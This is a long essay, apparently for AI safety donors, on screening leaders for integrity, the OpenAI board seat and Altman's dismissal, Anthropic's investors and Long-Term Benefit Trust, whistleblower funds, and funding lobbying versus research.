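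*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 estimates based on 576,460 data points and found that integrity tests predicted supervisors' ratings of job performance with a validity of 0.41, which is high for a questionnaire. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) combined 104 studies and found a validity of 0.15. Studies written by companies that sell the tests averaged 0.27, compared with 0.12 for the others.

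Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a validity of 0.32 for misconduct at work, which is closer to what a donor cares about. The validity was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 when it came from employers' records. Someone who admits to bad behaviour on a test will probably admit to it in a survey too, so the higher figure may partly measure candour. Employers don't catch all misconduct, which would make the lower figure too low.

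The two teams have not settled why their results differ. In *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, Van Iddekinge and colleagues report that only about 30% of the 1993 studies they could obtain met their standards. Some types of study they excluded gave suspiciously high results, with validities of up to 0.80 in polygraph studies. In *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012) objected that the newer analysis covered only part of the evidence.

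Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, compared the strongest studies from two meta-analyses that disagree about how well integrity tests predict conduct. These studies tested job applicants and later measured their conduct without relying on self-reports. Sackett and Schmitt think it unlikely that different rules for excluding studies explain the disagreement. Neither meta-analysis documented its individual estimates well enough for anyone to find the cause.

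The difference matters a good deal in practice. Suppose half of all employees misbehave and half score above the midpoint of a test. With a validity of 0.15, about 43% of high scorers and 58% of low scorers misbehave. With a validity of 0.41, the figures are about 30% and 71%, so even the better test passes many people who will misbehave.

Integrity tests would probably work less well on people seeking great power. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, a technical report on the 1993 research, warns that studies of current employees may overstate how well a test predicts misconduct by applicants. It also finds that the tests predict disruptive behaviour in general better than theft alone. They may be even worse at predicting something as specific as whether a chief executive will break a safety promise under pressure from investors. Candidates for such a job also have more to gain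 from faking their answers and are probably better at it.

Games with real money are harder to fake than questionnaires, because honesty costs the player money. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked more than 600 students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. No one could prove that a particular student had lied, but about a third reported totals above 172. An honest student would average 147 and exceed 172 only about 1% of the time.

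Students with above-average totals were about 6% more likely to want a government job. Hanna and Wang also gave the game to government nurses, and those who reported higher totals were more likely to miss work without a valid reason. The game can therefore predict some real misconduct, at least by people who don't expect the results to be used against them. If a funder used it to choose leaders, ambitious candidates would soon learn to report modest totals.

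The pattern was reversed in Denmark. For *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Barfort, Harmon and colleagues gave a similar game to more than 800 students in Copenhagen and found that the more honest ones preferred public service. The dishonest students cared more about money and were drawn to better-paid private jobs. Barfort and colleagues conclude that raising public salaries in Denmark would attract more dishonest candidates.

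These students were only stating preferences, and many will have ended up in other careers. But the contrast suggests that funders can influence who applies for a job as well as whom they choose. A position that offers a fortune, or opportunities for bribes, will attract people who want those things. Someone designing an AI oversight job might therefore get more honest applicants by paying enough to live on comfortably but not enough to get rich. But the job might also lose able people to AI companies, which pay far more.

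### What power does to people who have it

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave some participants power over other participants' money. These leaders could increase their own payment by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders with more followers or more discretion chose those options more often.

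A second experiment, with 240 people, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Those who had scored as more honest beforehand were less selfish at first, but their honesty did not protect them from being corrupted by power. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone. For a donor, this would mean that a good test of honesty predicts a leader's behaviour better in the first months than in later years.

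*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers first measured moral identity, meaning how central qualities such as fairness and compassion were to a person's view of themselves. Then 102 students wrote about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each could take up to 10 points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more points improved a student's odds of winning $100 but could exhaust the pool for everyone.

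Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and students with a strong one took about 5.5. A survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern. On this evidence, power makes people's existing character more visible, so choosing the right people would be especially worthwhile.

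The experiment by Bendahan and colleagues is more relevant because its leaders actually held power, while DeCelles and colleagues' students only recalled having it in a short writing task, a method with a mixed record when other researchers repeat the experiments. But both teams studied small sums over short periods. No laboratory can reproduce the position of a chief executive, who may spend ten years surrounded by people who depend on their approval, with billions of dollars at stake. Some of the powerful people in both studies behaved well, so a reasonable guess is that power weakens many people's integrity but not everyone's.

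Funders might also try to strengthen the character of people who already hold office. In *Altruism in Governance*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen report a randomised trial of training that presented empathy as useful to junior deputy ministers in Pakistan. The training raised measures of altruism by at least 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average official from the 50th percentile to about the 66th.

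The officials' behaviour changed too. Trained officials visited orphanages and volunteered in poor schools more often. Their blood donations doubled, but only when blood banks asked for their exact blood type. This suggests they were responding to need and not just trying to look generous, since any donation would have looked good.

This is the most promising result for a donor who wants to improve decision-makers, because training is cheap and works on people the donor did not choose. But altruism is not integrity. An official can give blood and still break a promise, and may even break it out of concern for others. The trial also involved officials early in their careers, for whom visiting an orphanage requires little sacrifice. It is unknown whether the training would help a senior official refuse a powerful company.

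### What a screen could achieve

An example shows how errors in recognising integrity combine with its loss in office. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates have integrity, and a screen passes 140 of them (70%) but also 160 of the other 800 (20%). Of the 300 who pass, 47% have integrity. If 70% of those keep it in office, 98 remain, or 33% of the 300 chosen.

The screen still helps a lot, because only 14% of candidates picked at random would have integrity after some time in office. The table shows what happens if one part of the example changes.

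| Change to the example | Chosen people who have integrity | Share after time in office |
|---|---|---|
| No screen | 20% | 14% |
| None | 47% | 33% |
| Screen passes 90% of those with integrity, not 70% | 53% | 37% |
| Screen wrongly passes 10% of the rest, not 20% | 64% | 45% |
| 90% keep their integrity, not 70% | 47% | 42% |
| Half of all candidates have integrity, not a fifth | 78% | 54% |

Rejecting more dishonest candidates helps more than rejecting fewer honest ones, because most candidates are dishonest. Improving the pool of applicants helps most, so the Danish and Indian results matter to anyone designing a job or fellowship.

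The example also makes a generous assumption about the screen's accuracy. Its results correspond to a correlation of about 0.44 between passing and having integrity, slightly above the 1993 estimate for integrity tests. If the correlation were 0.15 and the same number of people passed, 29% of those chosen would have integrity, falling after time in office to 20%, the same share as in the original pool. The comparison is rough, because integrity tests produce a range of scores and their validity was estimated for conduct at work. But it shows how much a donor's plan depends on judging character better than a typical employer does.

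Two screens could work much better than one. If the candidates who passed then faced a second, equally good screen that made independent mistakes, 75% of those who passed both would have integrity, and 53% would still have it after time in office. But the mistakes may not be independent. Someone who charms an interviewer has probably charmed their referees too, just as several technical safeguards can fail because of the same blind spot. A search of court records, or a conversation with former employees whom the candidate didn't suggest, would be a better second screen than another interview.

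### Keeping out the worst people

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, propose keeping power from people with strong "dark" traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism), which is a more modest aim than finding the best leaders. Their examples include Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They argue that such people are often drawn to power and skilled at getting it, and that advanced technology could make their rule more destructive and harder to end.

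Screening out dangerous people is easier in one respect, because a screen can reject many harmless candidates as long as enough good ones remain. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and a screen rejects 70% of them and 10% of the others. Six malevolent people and 882 others pass, so the share of malevolent people falls from 2% to about 0.7%. Such a screen might therefore remove about two thirds of the danger, even if it could do little to identify exceptional integrity.

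The same screen would reject 98 harmless people and only 14 malevolent ones. That may be acceptable when a foundation privately chooses whom to fund, but not when a government publicly bars someone from office. Rivals could use the label "malevolent" against each other, and a malevolent leader who controlled the test could use it to exclude honest opponents.

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that the most dangerous people are good at hiding these traits. They propose research into measures that can't be manipulated, possibly including brain imaging, before anyone relies on them to select leaders. Even with such measures, the people who already run companies and governments would have to agree to be tested, so the proposal looks more useful for deciding whom to promote than for dealing with them.

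Leaders can also do great harm without being malevolent. A conscientious chief executive who believes that a rival would be more reckless may decide to race, and a test for sadism wouldn't screen that person out. The case for excluding malevolent people is strongest where the danger is deliberate abuse, such as an AI-enabled seizure of power.

### How AI funders judge character

AI safety funders rely mainly on reputation and acquaintance. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* is an account by a regrantor, who gives away money on another donor's behalf. The regrantor rules out anyone who shows signs of low integrity or dark traits, has a short call with most grantees, and would rather fund people they have seen do good work than people who write good applications. They don't mind funding friends, because they have longer to observe a friend's character, but they won't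 fund romantic partners.

Years of observing someone should reveal more than an interview or a questionnaire. But a friend is more likely to excuse bad behaviour and has no access to people outside the circle. The method would also be hard to scale. The regrantor's grants are mostly below $50,000. Even at $50,000 each, it would take about 940 grants to distribute the $47 million that each investigator on Coefficient Giving's technical team handled in 2025.

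Regrantors also have to decide how much weight to give other funders' decisions. If nobody else has funded a promising applicant, other funders may have missed an opportunity, or they may know something bad about the person. One regrantor thinks good small projects often go unfunded, so he or she worries little about this. A commenter replied that ignoring other funders would lead to overrating applicants, while deferring to them too much would repeat their mistakes. Funders could reduce the problem by telling one another why they rejected someone, although an unfair accusation might then follow a person from funder to funder.

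Members of the AI safety community disagree about how much integrity it has. One member thinks people are more likely to be deliberately deceived when dealing with the community than with a political party, a university department or a typical start-up, though less likely than with the AI companies. This member blames competence and ideology more than bad character, because in this member's view many in the community are unusually good at planning how to influence others and believe that a good enough cause can justify misleading people.

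Someone who had been a member for ten years replied that they had never seen such planning, and that a group can rehearse its message carefully and still be strict about telling the truth, including about its uncertainties. Part of the disagreement is about who belongs to the community. The critic includes safety-minded staff at AI companies, whom they estimate at about half of it, while some defenders seem to be thinking mainly of nonprofits. Nobody offers a measurement of how common dishonesty is, and people who avoid dishonest colleagues will see less of it.

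Another member thinks self-deception is the more common problem. People who find a belief useful for the cause may stop questioning it and repeat it sincerely. Someone who has deceived themselves would pass a test for lying, so a funder should also ask when a candidate last gave up a belief that was useful to them.

### The Bankman-Fried misjudgement

The critic's main example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the FTX exchange and the donor behind the Future Fund. As a student he met William MacAskill, who was then building effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. MacAskill encouraged him to make money to give away. Bankman-Fried later said he would donate nearly all of his fortune, and he became known for driving an ordinary Toyota.

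About $8 billion of customers' money was missing when FTX failed. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. After the collapse, he agreed in messages to a Vox reporter that much of his talk about ethics had been a front.

Several senior colleagues left Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2018 after a dispute over his conduct. According to a 2023 investigation by *TIME*, some of them warned leaders of the effective altruism movement that he was untrustworthy. Professional investors with far more money at stake misjudged him too. The venture capital firm Sequoia put more than $200 million into FTX and lost all of it.

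One case can't show how often funders misjudge people, and the warnings look clearer now than they did in 2018. But the case shows that generosity and agreement about the importance of AI risk are weak signs of integrity. Bankman-Fried was generous with other people's money. Someone who thinks the future of humanity is at stake has a reason to keep difficult promises, but can also use that belief to excuse breaking them.

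Grant recipients had a further reason to overlook warnings about a donor, because acting on them would mean giving up money, whereas a funder can save money by rejecting an applicant it doubts. Charities have little incentive to pay for their own investigations of major donors for the same reason, which is an argument for an independent body that checks large donors on behalf of many charities.

### Choosing good people or binding bad ones

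Ordinary rules might have stopped the fraud at FTX without anyone having to judge Bankman-Fried's character. For example, an independent custodian could have held the customers' money, and an outside auditor could have checked that it was there. Many of FTX's companies never held a board meeting.

Jones and Olken's results also support rules, since leaders had the largest effects where parties and legislatures did not constrain them. Constraints make a country less dependent on who is in charge, but they also limit what a good leader can do. That may be a good tradeoff if a donor's main concern is a catastrophe, because one disastrous leader can do harm that several excellent ones could not undo.

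Rules can also make better use of the few honest people a screen finds. Suppose a company has five directors, each with an independent 33% chance of having integrity, as in the example above. If stopping a dangerous release takes a majority, the chance that enough directors have integrity is only 20%. If any director can call in outside investigators, only one needs integrity, and the chance of that is 86%. Even without a screen, when each director's chance is 14%, the chance that at least one has integrity is 53%. In this example, letting any director call in investigators helps more than the screen does. A single director could abuse that right, so using it should trigger an investigation and not an automatic halt.

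Some people want to remove judgements of character from AI funding almost entirely. One proposal would hold grants in escrow until monitoring hardware confirmed that a recipient was doing the safety work it had promised. The hardware is still immature, and it could show that a company had run a particular program but not that the research was honest or useful.

Rules depend on people to write, enforce and keep them, and Anthropic did not keep its pledge to pause. Rules also can't cover every situation, particularly when the technology changes within months, so leaders will still have to make judgements like OpenAI's over GPT-6.1 Astra.

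A donor with a limited budget could mainly screen the people who write and enforce the rules, such as regulators, auditors and directors with a right to investigate. These jobs offer less wealth than running an AI company, so they may attract candidates who are more honest. They also require less discretion than a chief executive's job, and in experiments by Bendahan and colleagues, people with less discretion were less corrupt. Integrity matters most in a founder with unchecked control, but a donor seldom has any say in choosing one.

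## Buying influence over AI companies: board seats, investments and trusts

A donor who can't choose an AI company's founder may still buy some influence over the company. Open Philanthropy paid for a seat on OpenAI's board, and wealthy people worried about AI risk bought some of the first shares in Anthropic. Anthropic's founders later gave an independent trust a say in who sits on the company's board. The best evidence about these arrangements comes from cases where someone tried to use their influence, or had good reason to use it and didn't.

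### The OpenAI board seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in three yearly payments. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were responsible for overseeing safety and governance work. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement in response. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the grantmaker expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the work the money would pay for.

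Open Philanthropy wanted to prepare for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, so it preferred a close relationship with a leading developer to any single line of research. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, study of future policy problems and good basic research.

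Open Philanthropy believed that OpenAI's leaders shared its values, but it had close personal ties to the company. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. Both researchers left OpenAI within four years, while other people remained in charge.

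In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money mattered little to OpenAI, its real gain was the endorsement of a safety funder. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a respondent with inside knowledge gave a friendlier account, saying that young companies normally offer seats to large early backers and that Sam Altman's attitude was closer to an invitation than a sale. If so, Open Philanthropy might have got the seat for less money.

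The same respondent, who had reread the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky, thought that without the grant OpenAI would probably have raised its next round before 2019 or received more from its other donors. A critic compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a model that attracts huge investment. An extra $30 million would give a lab with no other money a 26% chance of success. It would raise the chance from 63% to 73% for a lab that already had $100 million, and from 95% to 96% for one with $300 million.

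The respondent rejected the comparison, having watched investors fund another AI lab, Vicarious, based on its story and some modest milestones. OpenAI's first donors had promised up to $1 billion, but $30 million was still a large gift compared with the $38 million that Elon Musk, its main early funder, put in during the first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to concrete changes at OpenAI. The respondent wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to think about them, but that legal limits might prevent a fuller account. Influence on a board is hard to prove even without such limits. After Musk left in 2018, OpenAI listed a four-person board of Karnofsky and three co-founders, so he could try to persuade the others but could not outvote them.

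### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Karnofsky had left the board by 17 November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors were in a very strong legal position because their nonprofit controlled the whole company, and the independent directors, who included Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, owned no shares in it.

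OpenAI's board agreed to reinstate Sam Altman after four days. Mira Murati, the board's interim chief executive, campaigned for his return. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who threatened to resign unless it gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power.

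The settlement put Altman back in charge under a new board, chaired by Bret Taylor. Toner, McCauley and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, lost their seats. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor thanked Microsoft's executives for their support and announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the old directors had acted within their powers, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI said they had removed him because they had lost trust in him, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. It also said they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, and had not warned important partners or let Altman answer their concerns.

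The directors who oversaw this review had replaced the directors it criticised, and OpenAI published only the summary. Toner and McCauley said in a statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024). Both testified at a trial in 2026 about concerns over Altman's truthfulness (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

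Even if safety played no part, the episode tested whether the board could remove a leader it no longer trusted, a power any safety-minded board would need. The directors had enough votes, but they couldn't run the company without its staff, many of whom owned shares that would have lost most of their value if it collapsed. Microsoft had no seat on the board, yet its willingness to hire everyone probably influenced the outcome more than the directors' votes did.

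The directors couldn't convince even the chief executive they had just appointed. They might have held out if they had started with an outside investigator's report, a willing successor and an explanation ready for the staff. A donor could pay for some of this preparation, such as independent lawyers for directors, at a small fraction of the cost of the 2017 grant. We can't tell from one episode whether it would have been enough.

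### What OpenAI's nonprofit kept

OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its business became a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. According to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, but only the foundation appoints the board. A safety committee at the foundation can also halt a model's release.

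The right to appoint and remove directors is much the same power that failed in 2023. When the restructuring took effect, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation would have had to overrule decisions its own members had made. Christiano has since joined the foundation's board, but has only one vote.

Open Philanthropy received no shares for its grant, so it has no claim on the foundation's holdings.

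Musk sued OpenAI to hold it to its original purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The jury therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its early donors. A donor who wants to enforce a condition would do well to put it in writing and sue promptly if the recipient breaks it.

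By then Musk had founded xAI, and Amodei had left OpenAI with a group of colleagues to found Anthropic. OpenAI therefore had two more competitors, both started by people who could not steer it as they wished or preferred to work elsewhere.

### Early money in Anthropic

Anthropic raised its first $124 million in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety and one of the engineers who created Skype, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. In 2022 Amodei said that Anthropic needed models close to the state of the art to study the safety problems they raise, but he thought it shouldn't race ahead of other companies or build bigger models than theirs.

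Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic if he hadn't. His wealth also grows most if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks his donations are most needed. It isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined to invest, though he allows that the difference may not be visible yet.

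Wei Dai had the same opportunity and turned it down. He didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, become biased in its favour, or take part in something he thought would increase the risk. Tallinn admits that the concern about signalling approval made him hesitate, and that having investors like him may have helped Anthropic recruit. Another critic proposed that investors publish their worries about a company before they buy its shares, so that engineers thinking of joining know what to watch for.

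The easier an investor is to replace, the less harm the investment does and the less influence it buys. If other investors would readily have replaced Tallinn's money, it did little to speed up Anthropic, but threatening to withhold it would also have given him little leverage, and the founders had no need to offer him much power in return. Tallinn may still have had some bargaining power, because he thinks the founders didn't want venture capitalists' pursuit of profit to shape their early strategy.

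FTX later invested $500 million, far more than the entire first round, but its shares had no voting rights. When FTX collapsed, the shares passed to its bankruptcy estate, which sold them to repay creditors.

The policy also works badly if dangerous AI comes soon, as Tallinn acknowledges, because shares in private companies are hard to sell. More than five years passed between his investment and Anthropic's listing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives some of his money, increased its grants from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, but a shortage of cash still limited what he could give.

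Anthropic's success may also give the company influence over the people who are supposed to watch it. If its employees become the main funders of AI safety groups, those groups may hesitate to call for limits on Anthropic, even if no donor asks them to hold back. A critic of the arrangement proposed testing this worry with two predictions. If it is justified, money from Anthropic shares should make up over 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years, and groups that call for binding limits should grow more slowly than the rest.

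AI company employees hold varied opinions, and some may fund criticism of their employer. Government money and donors from outside the AI industry would also reduce these employees' influence.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to choose directors who would protect the company's mission. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect their own successors, so a donor can't buy a place among them. The Trust owns a single share, which pays nothing and which it can't sell. Anthropic changed the Trust's powers over the seven-seat board when it listed its shares in November 2026.

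| Who elects the directors | Early October 2026 | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust alone | 4 | 3 |
| Common shareholders | 2 | 3, with founders casting 50.1% of the votes |
| Investors with preferred shares | 1 | 0 |
| The Trust, with a board committee's consent | 0 | 1 |

The Trust's majority was already fragile before the listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the Trust's four seats was empty in October, and the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie. If the three sitting directors chosen by the Trust had voted against the other three, Amodei's side would have won.

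Now the Trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders will probably control the committee, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Nasdaq normally allows only independent directors on such a committee, but exempts companies in which one shareholder can elect most of the board.

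Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The Trust's formal majority therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can block the Trust's fourth director.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before. They exercise it through a separate company in which each of the seven founders has one vote while they remain, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four founders can therefore decide shareholder votes on general matters. Anthropic argues that the founders are the right people to protect its mission. Their votes do make it much harder for investors to force a takeover or a change of strategy, but give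 no protection against the founders themselves.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly and would have to act through the directors it elects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but regards it as a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. That description fits the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

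The Trust has done little publicly besides choose directors. The hardest test of its influence so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Earlier versions of the policy containing the pledge had required the board to consult the Trust about changes. The trustees must either have accepted the change or been unable to stop it. The agreement setting out their powers was still secret in early October, so outsiders couldn't judge what they could have done.

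The listing also gave outsiders a small new power. In Delaware, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to consider its public purpose if together they own at least 2% of the company or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Such a suit would be hard to win, because the courts defer to directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it.

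### What competition leaves to careful leaders

Anthropic dropped the pledge on the grounds that a careful company that stops alone falls behind less careful ones. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Critics answer that Anthropic could foresee competition when it made the pledge, and that a company facing no competition would hardly need such a pledge. The change also gives other companies a reason to doubt any later promise.

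The disagreement depends largely on how much one company's pause would slow everyone else. A less careful rival might take over the paused company's customers. But a pause could slow the whole field if rivals depend on copying the leader or would feel pressure to follow its example. Nobody has tested this with a long pause; OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks.

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This is some evidence that one company's example can influence another, at least when following it requires little sacrifice.

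Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing, published the following month, as confirmation that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. He says its core business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that it tells investors it would otherwise lose to its rivals. He also criticises it for playing down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that rate. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty of paying, because revenue had grown by 45% in three months and the payments fall due over several years. Mowshowitz also counts $131 billion on hand before the listing, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the listing brought in about $117 billion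 more. Anthropic could probably afford to pause for a few weeks, but pausing for a year would be much harder, even if its leaders wanted to.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers have also become shareholders. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the listing and Broadcom about $1 billion. Anthropic has created a class of shares for business partners that carries no general voting rights, but a partner can have influence without votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023.

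In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI firms asked the US government in a letter to back tools for pacing AI development. They wanted a limit that would also apply to their employers' competitors. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got a board decision reversed within days by threatening to leave. A letter to the government puts far less pressure on a company than such a threat, but many employees who could make that threat own shares that a slowdown might make less valuable.

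### Support for insiders

Donors can also help employees report dangers or resign. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the threat after the terms became public. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's confidentiality agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

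After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors. Someone with a complaint about a senior executive may not trust a hotline that the company runs, and may not know what they can legally tell anyone else. A California law in force since January 2026 bars large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic risks, and lets staff who win in court recover their legal fees. But a case can take years, and many other employees have weaker protection.

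A donor could pay for a lawyer before an employee speaks out, and for living costs afterwards. If that cost $500,000 a person, a donor could support 60 people with $30 million, the size of the OpenAI grant. This wouldn't compensate someone for giving up millions of dollars in shares, so it would mainly help people who are willing to lose that money but still need an income.

Companies would accuse such a fund of buying testimony. The fund could weaken that accusation by setting its payments in advance, leaving decisions to people who don't know what the employee will reveal, and also supporting employees who resign without accusing anyone. It would also have to protect confidential information about how to build or misuse dangerous systems.

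Another drawback of paying people to resign is that the employees most willing to give up money over safety may be the ones a company most needs to keep. Once they leave, they can no longer see what it is doing. For many of them, a lawyer who helps them stay and report a problem safely would be more useful than an income after they quit. Their reports would still need to reach a director or regulator with the power to act on them.

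## Paying for political influence: elections, lobbying and public service

Regulators can act on an employee's warning only if the law lets them, and AI companies spend heavily to influence the law. Donors who want stricter rules can pay for lobbying, help elect sympathetic candidates, or place technical experts in government offices. The results are hard to check because nobody can rerun an election or a vote on a bill without the donors' money.

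### Moving money from research to lobbying

In 2026 one advocate urged AI safety donors to stop giving to research and fund lobbying instead. Eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which the advocate took to be the largest safety group of its kind, spent $310,000. That ratio of about 340 to one exaggerates the imbalance, because the companies also lobby about taxes, privacy and competition law, and other safety groups lobby too. A fairer comparison is with OpenAI, which spent $2.99 million in 2025, up from $260,000 in 2023 and nearly ten times the Action Fund's total.

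Research groups receive much larger sums. According to the advocate, Coefficient Giving granted $36.6 million to Redwood Research in 2025 and nearly $40 million to MATS, a fellowship for safety researchers. The advocate found only three policy grants among the 158 grants on the funder's list for that year.

That count was too low because the advocate had only searched the list for the word "policy". A reader pointed out five more grants of over $1 million each, including one to GovAI, a research centre, and one to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The advocate accepted the correction but replied that all five recipients seemed to be charities, which can do little lobbying. The advocate found only one large gift to a lobbying group, $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024.

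Another reader objected that what a group does matters more than its legal type. Some charities, such as MIRI and PauseAI US, campaign publicly about AI risk but do little lobbying, and most of them are also short of money. If so, the shortage comes at least partly from funders' dislike of advocacy, and a donor could help these charities and still get a tax deduction.

The deduction is valuable. Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a research charity. Since 2026, federal law has excluded the first 0.5% of income from the deduction, in this case $25,000, and capped the saving at 35% of the rest. The donor saves 35% of $975,000, or $341,250, so the gift costs $658,750. For the same cost, the donor could give a lobbying group only $658,750, because that gift earns no deduction.

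To justify the switch, a dollar spent on lobbying must therefore do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar spent on research. For small gifts, the required multiple falls to one. An engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no deduction either way, because the whole gift falls within the excluded 0.5% of income. For an Anthropic employee whose company adds $3 to each dollar, the charity receives $4 million from the $1 million gift, and the required multiple rises to about six. Gifts of shares complicate the calculation, since a donor can usually avoid capital gains tax by giving them to either kind of group.

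### Whether political will is the bottleneck

The head of a French think tank that briefs officials about AI risk makes the broader argument that safety now depends more on political will than on research. Companies don't use many of the methods they already have. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice already found in the industry would score 59%, without any new discovery. Governments are slow too. The American government's AI plan mentioned screening orders for synthetic DNA, but no law requires it.

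One researcher at Redwood Research has tried to estimate the value of more political will. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% with today's level of effort, and about 19% with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. He had earlier put the second figure at 7%, which shows how uncertain such estimates are. A donor also needs to know how much a grant would improve the chance of getting an agreement, which these estimates don't cover.

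By mid-2026, about 40 of the 535 members of Congress had spoken publicly about AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. The think tank's head counts only about three who have gone much further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, for example, have proposed mandatory tests of advanced systems before release. American AI governance has roughly 3.6 researchers for each advocate, and the think tank's head would like at least as many advocates as researchers.

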